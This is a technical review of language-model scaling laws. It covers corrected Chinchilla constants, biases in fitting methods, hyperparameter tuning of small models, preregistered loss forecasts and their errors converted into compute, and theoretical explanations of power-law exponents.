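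All of these faults affect small models most. At the lowest budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the hyperparameters each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 nats, but at the highest budgets they barely changed it. Such faults change the slope of the fitted curve, and extrapolation magnifies the error. They do not show up as a poor fit. The first row of the table comes from fits with an *R*² of 0.998 or more, meaning that a straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for nearly all of the variation in the best model size.

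Porian and colleagues ran much smaller experiments than Hoffmann and colleagues. They also tuned their models at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, though they estimate that the effect is small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports Porian and colleagues' conclusion, since it found that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice still held after various changes to the original analysis.

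### Correcting the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' direct fit gave a lower exponent for model size (0.46) than their other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated that fit on runs recovered from a published chart and found that the reported constants did not match the data. The reported uncertainty intervals were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

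The optimiser had stopped too early because of a poor choice of scale for the error it was minimising, and the rounding of the constants biased the formula's predictions. Pearce and Song list the corrected constants, which give

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.817 + 482.0/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.4/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸.

The earlier prediction for Chinchilla now becomes:

- 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, and 482.0 / 5,915 = 0.081.
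- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658 is about 27,740, and 2085.4 / 27,740 = 0.075.
- The total is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 nats per token.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's budget | 32 billion | 73 billion |
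| Best number of tokens for that budget | 3.0 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

The correction hardly changes the predicted loss, but it more than doubles the estimated best model size, bringing it close to the size DeepMind chose. The corrected exponent for model size is 0.51, in line with the other two methods. The correction also greatly changes the split between reducible and irreducible loss, which affects predictions for much larger models.

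### Bias in the parabola method

In 2026, Czech and colleagues showed that fitting a parabola to each equal-compute curve can give the wrong answer even when the data contain no noise, although the method looks safer than searching for five constants at once.

A parabola is symmetric, but the curve of loss against model size is symmetric only if *α* and *β* are equal. If they differ, one side of the curve is steeper, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies to one side of the true minimum. The shift depends on the two exponents and the range of model sizes in the grid, but not on the compute budget, so every estimate of the best size is off by the same factor. The line fitted to these estimates therefore has the right slope but sits too high or too low.

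Czech and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data generated from Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, extrapolating from at most 10²¹ FLOP to 10²⁴. When each grid ran from half to twice the best size, the method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3%. When it ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the error was 5.1%. On an invented formula in which *α* was three times *β*, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%. Language data usually give exponents much closer together, but the exponents for models that combine text with images or sound can be very far apart.

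Badly placed grids add another error. Researchers have to guess where the minimum will be, and the guess may get worse as budgets grow. If it does, the slope of the fitted line changes, and the error grows the further the line is extrapolated. In the worst combination that Czech and colleagues simulated, the predicted best number of tokens was off by about 35%.

Czech and colleagues also reanalysed the runs behind Meta's Llama 3, using points they read off a published chart. Compared with a direct fit, the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest model's budget by about 60%. Training at that split would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% confidence interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Lopsided curves can't explain much of this, because *α* and *β* were nearly equal for Llama 3. When the researchers removed runs from badly centred or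 nearly flat curves, the two methods almost agreed.

Their remedy is to simplify the direct fit. For any given *α* and *β*, the formula is linear in the other three constants, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. The computer then searches over two numbers instead of five. In the five-constant search, changing *A* or *B* near the best fit barely affects the error, so an optimiser can easily stop before reaching their best values.

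### How much depends on the researcher's choices

These corrections concern a few well-documented studies. *(MIS)FITTING* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and checked whether readers could repeat the work. Forty-five of the papers gave a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted a curve, and 19 provided the code for their analysis. Most reported no meaningful test of their law.

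Li and colleagues then refitted three sets of runs while changing one choice at a time. They used the runs recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' chart, Porian and colleagues' models, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Many of the choices changed the recommended split between model size and data:

- **The range of sizes.** Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended number of tokens per parameter.
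- **The range of ratios.** Fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter recommended fewer than 18 for large budgets. Fits to runs with at least 22 recommended more than 22.
- **The learning rate.** Using one learning rate for all models, instead of the best one for each, changed the results dramatically.
- **The starting point of the search.** On the recovered runs, a search that started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants ended very near them, although a search from the full grid of starting points found a better fit.

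They could not get a sensible result from Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Every variation of the fitting procedure they tried put the best amount of training data at a single token. They suspect this is partly because the original paper left out many details of its method.

Li and colleagues mostly compared recommended splits, which are hard to determine because the loss changes so little near the optimum, so their results don't show that forecasts of the loss vary as widely. But the choice of formula can affect those forecasts too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data are no longer separate terms. On one collection of runs, it reduced the error of the farthest extrapolations only slightly when fitted to the full grid, but by a factor of about six when fitted to an L-shaped part of it.

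### Hundreds of configurations for each size

Li and colleagues' survey strengthened the view that laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from researchers tuning small models far too little, not from the models' size.

They trained models with roughly 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters to fit the law, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. For each size, they drew settings at random for the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warm-up and three other hyperparameters. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the lowest loss at each combination of model size and data. The result depended on how many configurations they had tried:

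| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including a configuration this good for the smaller model and about a 73% chance for the larger one. With too few tries, the small models' losses are too high by varying amounts, which hides the curve.

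Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of hyperparameters have a real effect on the loss. If there are *γ* such directions, and random variation between runs is negligible, the expected gap between the best of *m* random configurations and the optimum shrinks in proportion to *m* to the power −2/*γ*. Getting as close to the optimum as 100 configurations do when *γ* is 2 takes about 14 configurations when *γ* is 1 and about 860 when *γ* is 3. The estimates of *γ* fell towards 1 as models grew, so researchers can do most of the tuning on small models, which need the least compute. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

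Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues got reasonable laws from all six ways of counting parameters they tried. This doesn't contradict Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues tested predictions of the loss, while Pearce and Song studied how to divide compute between model size and data. Learning-rate decay also affects the two questions differently. It barely changed the best split in Porian and colleagues' experiments but reduced the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' loss predictions by 98%.

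### Modelling the hyperparameters instead

Developers can't always train with the best hyperparameters. A large computing cluster may need bigger batches than would be ideal for the model. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) therefore treats the hyperparameters as inputs to the prediction. Its method learns from badly tuned runs as well as good ones.

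They started with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters and trained it on the records of 3,225 runs from two open research projects. The model takes a run's settings, including the network's shape, the number of tokens, the optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size, and predicts a correction to the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for a run of that size. A developer can use it to compare many combinations of settings for a new run and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

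All the training records came from models below 430 million parameters. The method was then tested on larger models, trained with up to ten times as much compute as any run in those records. Its average error was more than 40% lower than the formula's on one project's runs and more than 20% lower on the other's. The comparison put the formula at a disadvantage, because it gives the same prediction for every run with the same model size and data, however well the run was tuned. But the method also chose learning rates and batch sizes about as well as a rule that other researchers had designed for that purpose.

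Zhang and colleagues do not expect the method to work on completely new architectures or datasets without further training on runs that use them. The method also relies on a fitted formula for the basic effect of scale, so its long extrapolations are still uncertain.

### How small errors grow

Even with thorough tuning, each measured loss is slightly wrong. Lourie and colleagues calculated how such an error affects an extrapolation in the simplest case, a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose that the fit uses *K* equally spaced model sizes, numbered from 1 to *K*, and let *c* be the middle of the range, (*K* + 1)/2. A small percentage error at size *j* then changes the prediction at position *t* by that error multiplied by

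1/*K* + 12(*j* − *c*)(*t* − *c*) / (*K*(*K*² − 1)).

For four sizes, each twice the one before, the formula gives these effects:

| Model whose loss is 1% too high | Change in prediction at 8 times the largest size | At about 1,000 times the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1.1% | −3.2% |
| Second | −0.2% | −0.9% |
| Third | +0.7% | +1.4% |
| Largest | +1.6% | +3.7% |

The models at the ends of the range have the most influence on the fitted line. If the smallest model is poorly tuned, its loss is too high, which makes the line too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

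A small error in the exponent has the same kind of effect. Suppose one fit gives the reducible loss an exponent of 0.05 and another gives it 0.06. After a tenfold increase in compute, the fits predict that 89% and 87% of the reducible loss will remain, a difference that noise can easily hide. After a 10,000-fold increase, they predict 63% and 58%. If 0.05 is right, reaching 58% takes about 63,000 times the original compute, more than six times what the other fit predicts.

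This calculation assumes that the researcher knows the irreducible loss. In practice, the researcher has to estimate it in the same fit as the exponent, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. A higher irreducible loss leaves less reducible loss, which must then fall faster to match the same measurements. The next table compares the earlier imaginary law with a second one. The first has an irreducible loss of 1.5, and its reducible loss drops 20% for every tenfold increase in compute. The second has an irreducible loss of 1.8 and a drop of 30%.

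| Compute | Loss if the irreducible loss is 1.5 | Loss if it is 1.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.300 | 2.290 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 2.140 | 2.143 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 1.910 | 1.968 | 0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.762 | 1.882 | 0.120 |

Up to 100 units of compute, the two laws differ by no more than 0.01 nats. Kaplan and colleagues saw variation of about 0.02 nats between repeated runs, so no test on runs in that range could distinguish the laws. At a million units, they differ by 0.12 nats. The two versions of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also diverge as compute grows. Their predictions differ by about 0.04 nats at the best split for Chinchilla's budget, and by 0.10 nats at 10,000 times that budget.

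Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. These estimates determine the prediction far enough beyond the data, and they don't become reliable until the runs are large enough for the curve to start flattening.

The problem can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal numbers before each processing step with ones that do so afterwards. The "before" design did better at the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the extrapolated curves showed the "after" design eventually overtaking it, at sizes beyond any they had tested, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, the "before" design stayed ahead. They chose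 the "before" design, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the runs they had measured.

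## How well loss predictions have held on larger runs

A successful loss forecast means more if the target model uses far more compute than the runs used to fit the scaling law. Researchers usually give this gap as a ratio. A forecast also means more if they made it before they knew the large model's loss, because researchers who already know it can drift towards fitting choices that reproduce it.

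### Forecasts made before the result was known

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training had started, but used none of that run's results. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The gap in compute between the small models and GPT-4 is far larger than in the later public tests, but outsiders can't judge the result closely because OpenAI called the accuracy high without giving an error figure, plotted compute only relative to GPT-4, and kept the model's size and data secret.

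Marin, an open research project, later tested a loss forecast on Delphi, a series of models it trained with a single recipe on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and preregistered a forecast for the largest, meaning they recorded it before they knew the result. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Its final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, according to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, another model in the series.

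Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a second forecast by the same team. The model has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Marin preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, which is good for a developer but is still an error in the forecast.

The most detailed record comes from particle physics. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, worked with jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Their transformer reads each particle as a token and assigns the whole jet to one of 210 classes, so the loss measures how well it predicts the class instead of the next token. They trained models at ten compute budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and kept the best run for each combination of budget and model size. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues'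 formula to the resulting 136 losses. Only afterwards did they train five larger models:

| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest budget in the fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
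| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The mean error was 0.26%, and the largest error came at the shortest extrapolation. The five models differed only in size, and each went through the same data about 2.8 times. Their measured losses were so close together that guessing 0.77 for every model, a value chosen with hindsight, would have given a mean error of only about 1%. Predicting how much a larger model gains is harder. The law predicted that loss would fall by 0.0240 from the smallest model to the largest, but it fell by 0.0276, so the predicted gain was 13% too low.

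Researchers can also freeze a law and then check it on new runs. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that a frozen law that accounts for learning rate and batch size had a mean error of 0.32% on runs with up to about ten times the compute.

### Tests without a forecast on record

Developers often over-train a model, which means that they use far more text than is compute-optimal for its budget. The model is then smaller than the optimum and costs less to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a law could predict the loss of such models. They assumed that *α* and *β* are equal in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If *M* is the number of tokens per parameter, a budget of *C* buys √(*C*/6*M*) parameters and √(*CM*/6) tokens, and the formula becomes

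*L* = *E* + (*aM*ʰ + *bM*⁻ʰ) *C*⁻ʰ,

where *h* is half of *α*. For each value of *M*, the reducible loss then follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, and all the lines are parallel. Runs at one ratio determine the slope, and a run at a second ratio helps to show how far the line shifts.

A scaling law fitted to five small runs predicted the loss of two larger models, each with an error of 0.7%. Four of the runs trained models with 11 to 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained the smallest model again on 320 tokens per parameter. The five runs used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One of the larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, using about 300 times the compute of the five runs combined. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, which is close to the compute-optimal balance between parameters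 and tokens.

The forecast took more compute in total, because Gadre and colleagues had first searched through 435 small models for good settings. They had also already checked the trend from their chosen settings against models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using a different mix of training text, so the test was not fully blind.

In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) used the 245 runs that other researchers had recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' chart. They fitted laws to the 221 smaller runs and predicted the losses of the 24 larger ones. The error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a surface that is quadratic in the logarithms of model size and data, and can therefore bend. Curvature may explain the difference, but this is a single split of one old dataset, and reading losses off a chart adds errors.

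Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on a much larger model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. Reflection first trained a series of smaller models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It reports that Beam matched its predicted performance on private collections of code and web text, but gives no error figure.

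The final extrapolation, from the 6-billion-parameter model to Beam, was short. If the smaller model trained on as many tokens per parameter as Beam, it used about a fifteenth of Beam's compute. Reflection also checked its projections by training the next-largest model from time to time, and adopted a new baseline only if the projection had held. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that such intermediate tests can reveal a changing slope before a developer commits a larger budget.

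| Test | Largest run in the fit | Target | Ratio of compute | Error | When the researchers made the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | GPT-4 | At least 10,000 | No figure | Just after launch, without partial results |
| Marin (Delphi) | About 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | About 300 | Within 0.2% | Before the run |
| Uslu and colleagues | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Five models, up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 to 113 | Mean 0.26%, maximum 0.66% | Before the runs |
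| Gadre and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Two models, up to 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 300 | 0.7% for each | No advance forecast on record |
| Zhao and Ren | 221 smaller runs | 24 larger runs | – | 1.34% or 0.79% | After the runs |
| Reflection AI | About 6 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 15 | No figure | Not stated |

### What a 1% error means in compute

Because most of a large model's loss is irreducible, a percentage of the total makes an error look smaller than it is. Chinchilla shows by how much. With the corrected constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, its predicted loss is 1.974 nats, of which 0.157 is reducible. Suppose that the measured loss turns out 1% higher:

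- 1% of 1.974 is 0.020 nats.
- The reducible loss is then 0.176 instead of 0.157, which is 12.6% higher.
- Along the compute-optimal path, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −*αβ*/(*α* + *β*), or −0.178 with the corrected exponents.
- The law therefore gives the measured loss at 1.126 to the power −1/0.178, or 0.51 times the compute.

If a model's measured loss is 1% higher than the forecast, then according to the scaling law, the developer could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. If the measured loss is 1% lower, it matches what the law predicts for 2.1 times the compute.

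In general, let *e* be the error as a fraction of the forecast loss *L*, let *R* be the reducible part of the forecast, and let *g* be the exponent for compute. The corresponding factor in compute is

(1 + *eL*/*R*)¹ᐟᵍ.

For small errors at Chinchilla's budget, each 0.1% of loss corresponds to about 7% of compute. This percentage grows with the budget, because the reducible part of the loss shrinks while the irreducible part stays the same. The next table gives the ratio of each run's actual compute to the compute the law predicts for its measured loss.

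| Measured loss above the forecast by | Factor at Chinchilla's budget | Factor at 100 times that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.7% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 12 |
| 4% | 9.9 | 63 |

An error of 4%, which Choshen and colleagues considered about the best one can expect, would thus correspond to a tenfold difference in compute for a model like Chinchilla. Marin's 0.2% error would correspond to a difference of about 15%. These conversions are rough because the irreducible loss and exponent vary with the recipe and test text. They also depend heavily on the estimate of the irreducible loss. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, which leave a larger reducible part, a 1% error for Chinchilla corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute instead of 1.9.

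Developers make the same conversion when they compare recipes. In *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI fits a scaling law to baseline models of increasing scale, trains a model with a changed recipe, and calculates how much compute the baseline would need to reach the new model's loss. It divides this by the compute the new model used, so a result of 1.3 means the baseline would have needed 30% more. Microsoft repeats the comparison at several scales because the benefit of a change often shrinks as the compute budget grows.

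Reflection AI uses the same measure and treats a difference as real only if it equals a change of more than 5% in compute. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a 5% change in compute changes the loss by only 0.0014 nats, or 0.07%. Developers can work with such small differences when the baseline includes models of similar size, because they then hardly need to extrapolate. No public forecast of a large run's loss has shown that level of precision over a long extrapolation.

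### Accurate losses and the wrong model size

A scaling law can predict loss well and still give a poor split of compute between model size and data. Zhao and Ren's smaller runs produced a loss forecast with an error of 1.34%, but an uncorrected estimate from those runs gave a model size that was too large, with the best size growing as compute to the power of 0.67. Two corrections lowered the exponent to 0.56 and 0.53 and cut the penalty for choosing a poor split at high compute by 57% and 76%.

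After a hundredfold increase in compute, exponents of 0.67 and 0.53 give model sizes that differ by a factor of about 1.9. The loss hardly reflects a mistake of this size. Take the best split for Chinchilla's budget under the corrected formula, about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Doubling the model and halving the data changes the two parts of the reducible loss as follows:

| | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
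|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| Twice the parameters, half the tokens | 0.063 | 0.098 | 1.979 |

The total loss rises by 0.005 nats, or about 0.25%, which is smaller than most of the errors in the public tests. A developer therefore can't detect the mistake from a loss forecast, even though the mistake wastes about 16% of the compute and produces a model that costs roughly twice as much to run.

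The particle-physics law has the same weakness. When Uslu and colleagues refitted it to random subsets of their runs, the exponent for the best model size mostly fell between 0.17 and 0.30. For their full dataset, the law gave a best size of 100,000 parameters or fewer, smaller than any model they had trained, and they treat that figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also could not determine the irreducible loss, because values from zero to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well, a wide range when the total loss was only about 0.76.

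### Updating a forecast during the run

Once a large run has started, the developer can also use the losses recorded so far to predict the rest. *Meta Models* (2026) tests this on seven Delphi runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, with 81 other Delphi runs as background. At different points in each run, the task was to predict the remaining loss curve. Two of the methods were TabPFN, a neural network for making predictions from tables of data, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table gives the average error in nats over the remaining curve.

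| Forecast based on | After 20% of the run | After 50% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier runs only (TabPFN) | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| Earlier runs and the target's losses so far (TabPFN) | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Earlier runs and the target's losses so far (XGBoost) | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| A power law fitted to the target's losses so far | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.116 |
| The target's latest loss, with no further change | 0.173 | 0.114 | 0.163 |

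Using the target's early losses more than halved TabPFN's average error at the 20% mark, but the forecast improved for only four of the seven runs. At the 50% mark, it improved for three.

The power law did worst at the 80% mark, when it had the most data, probably because of the learning-rate schedule. Delphi's recipe lowers the learning rate only over the last 20% of a run, which makes the loss drop. At the 80% mark, the target's losses don't yet include this drop, which is present in the losses of finished runs. Choshen and colleagues had suggested training the target for about 30% of the planned run and extrapolating. The Delphi results suggest that a developer who does this should also use complete curves from smaller models.

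Even the better forecasts leave a lot of uncertainty about compute. Their average errors of 0.02 to 0.04 nats are at least as large as the error that corresponded to a factor of two in compute for Chinchilla. But these averages cover the whole remaining curve, so they can't be compared directly with errors in the final loss.

### Where forecasts fail

A forecast can fail because the large run differs from the small ones in more than scale. The law in *ArchSpace* overestimated the loss of every run that used a different warm-up and more tokens per parameter. Its error on these runs was 1.02%, compared with 0.32% in the earlier test. Random variation between runs would have produced errors in both directions, so the change of conditions had shifted the curve.

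Gadre and colleagues deliberately looked for such limits. Models trained on only five tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. For models trained on English web pages, the law often had a large error when predicting the loss on code, though it was reliable for the same models on German text. A developer therefore can't assume that a law that is accurate on web text will be as accurate on code.

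Repeated data can cause a similar problem. Beam trained on its code about 2.3 times on average, because the supply of good code is limited. A small model trained on far fewer tokens could finish without repeating any text, so its loss would not reflect the effect of repetition on the large model. Reflection AI therefore cut the available data in proportion to the length of each small run, so that every model repeated each source about as often as Beam would. The particle-physics law did well without this precaution, predicting the loss of models that made 2.8 passes over the data from small runs that made less than one.

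Other attempts to extrapolate the effect of repetition have failed badly. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) fitted laws to models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, and used them to choose how often a 520-million-parameter model should repeat its data. Two versions of the law gave a count of four for all three collections of text. The resulting loss was 0.07 nats higher than with the best count tested on one collection, and more than 1.1 nats higher on each of the other two. The study tested the choice of repetition count and not a forecast of the loss, but a developer who relied on that choice for either of those two collections would have trained a very poor model.

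Training can also go wrong in ways that curves from smaller runs don't show. Marin reports that for a 32-billion-parameter model it reused a training mixture and optimiser schedule that had worked well for an 8-billion-parameter model. After about 70,000 steps the loss became unstable, and the team had to change the recipe mid-run, so a forecast for the original recipe no longer applied.

Failed runs seldom appear in published tests. Zhang and colleagues removed unfinished, diverged and unstable runs from the open records they used before fitting. They also removed any run that ended more than 0.3 above the best loss for the same model size and data. This is sensible for learning how loss depends on a working recipe, but the published errors then leave out the risk that a developer's planned run will fail. Researchers also have less reason to publish a forecast that missed, particularly if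 nobody outside the team knew about it. Preregistering forecasts makes such misses visible. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering performance predictions before large runs would become a common goal in the field, but few developers have done so publicly.

The preregistered forecasts also concern runs that are fairly small by current standards. Marin's two targets used about 10²³ FLOP each. The main pretraining run of the base model for Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 used about 60 times as much, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. Beam's budget was about half of Microsoft's, but Reflection's statement that it matched the forecast could mean an error of 0.2% or of 2%. By the corrected Chinchilla law, even at Chinchilla's smaller budget, a 0.2% error corresponds to a 15% difference in compute and a 2% error to a factor of 3.5.

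## Why loss follows a power law, and what shifts the curve

Most of the public forecasts extrapolated a fitted curve to at most a few hundred times more compute, and they came close. Their accuracy is some reason to expect the curve to continue in the same way, but it doesn't explain why the curve has this shape. A theory that explains the power law could also indicate how far the curve continues and which changes to the training recipe would shift it.

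### Cutting the data into smaller regions

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from a problem that is simpler than language. A model has to approximate an unknown smooth function that takes *d* numbers as input. The argument runs as follows:

1. Divide the space of inputs into *N* equal cubes. The side *s* of each cube is then proportional to *N*⁻¹ᐟᵈ.
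2. Let the model make one straight-line approximation in each cube, so that the number of cubes is proportional to the number of parameters.
3. Within a cube, a straight-line approximation to a smooth function is off by an amount proportional to *s*².
4. The squared error is therefore proportional to *s*⁴. Cross-entropy behaves in the same way as it approaches the irreducible loss.
5. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to *N*⁻⁴ᐟᵈ.

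This is a power law whose exponent depends only on *d*. Text can vary in an enormous number of ways, but Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a trained network maps its inputs onto a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. For a real network, *d* is the dimension of this surface.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters corresponds to a *d* of about 53. Multiplying the parameters by ten then shortens the sides of the cubes by only 4%, which lowers the loss by 16% because loss is proportional to the fourth power of the side length. Halving the sides would require 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many parameters. In this picture, even a huge increase in model size changes the resolution only slightly, so there is little reason to expect the trend to change suddenly.

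Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory with "teacher" networks that had random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate each teacher. They also made a separate estimate of *d*, using the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The measured exponents were close to 4/*d*. Results from small image classifiers also fit the theory.

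The evidence from language models is much weaker. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was above 90, whereas the exponent of 0.076 implies 53. This doesn't refute the theory, because 4/*d* is only a lower bound on the exponent, and the loss can fall faster if the function has a simple structure, such as parts that the network can learn separately. But the theory describes the reducible loss, and 0.076 comes from a fit without an irreducible loss. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would correspond to a *d* of about 11.5, which is even further from 90.

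*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the amount of data, *D*. As training examples fill the manifold, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as *D*⁻¹ᐟᵈ, so the exponent for data should also be proportional to 1/*d*. This holds when the model is large compared with its data. When a small model has plenty of data, more data only averages out sampling noise, and the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1. Theorists had derived that exponent in the 1990s, and the manifold account explains why large networks on real data improve much more slowly.

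Bahri and colleagues found exponents near 4/*d* in teacher–student experiments, but the relation was less clear for standard image datasets. Grouping 100 image categories into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it substantially. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses the theory in reverse, inferring a dimension of at least about 7.4 from a fitted data exponent of 0.54. This calculation assumes the theory is correct and doesn't test it, because nobody measured the dimension independently.

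The manifold account also implies that the power law in model size ends when the model starts to overfit a finite dataset or when the loss nears the irreducible loss. The largest size that still follows the law should grow exponentially with *d*. Sharma and Kaplan also mention that the manifold may be very thin in some directions, which only large models can resolve. The effective dimension would then rise, and the exponent would fall at a scale that small runs could not reveal.

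### Deriving an exponent from statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data from two measurements of a text collection. They consider models that are limited by data and not by size or compute:

1. Tokens that stand *n* places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as *n*⁻ʳ.
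2. In a sample of *D* tokens, random error in a measured correlation is proportional to 1/√*D*. A model can learn to use a token *n* places back only if the correlation is stronger than this error.
3. The greatest usable distance, called the prediction horizon, therefore grows as *D* to the power 1/(2*r*).
4. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a limit as *n*⁻ʰ when a reader knows the *n* tokens before it.
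5. The reducible loss therefore falls as *D* to the power −*h*/(2*r*).

They measured *r* and *h* for two collections, TinyStories, which consists of short stories written by language models, and WikiText-103:

| | *r* | *h* | Predicted data exponent | Reducible loss removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

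For TinyStories, ten times as much data extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7. Raising 3.7 to the power −0.325 gives 0.65, which is the 35% reduction in the table.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on samples of different sizes, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. They also compared the loss at each distance *n* separately, and the curves nearly coincided after rescaling with the measured *r* and *h*. None of these predictions used a constant fitted to the learning curves.

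Developers can't yet replace small training runs with this calculation. Counting how often every long sequence occurs is infeasible, so the researchers estimated *h* from the losses of trained models. The theory also gives only the exponent, and forecasting the loss also requires the constant and the irreducible loss.

The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The law should stop holding once the horizon reaches the longest text the model can read. In WikiText-103, the correlations start to weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the rate for shorter distances. By their argument, the exponent should change once the dataset is large enough to push the horizon past that point.

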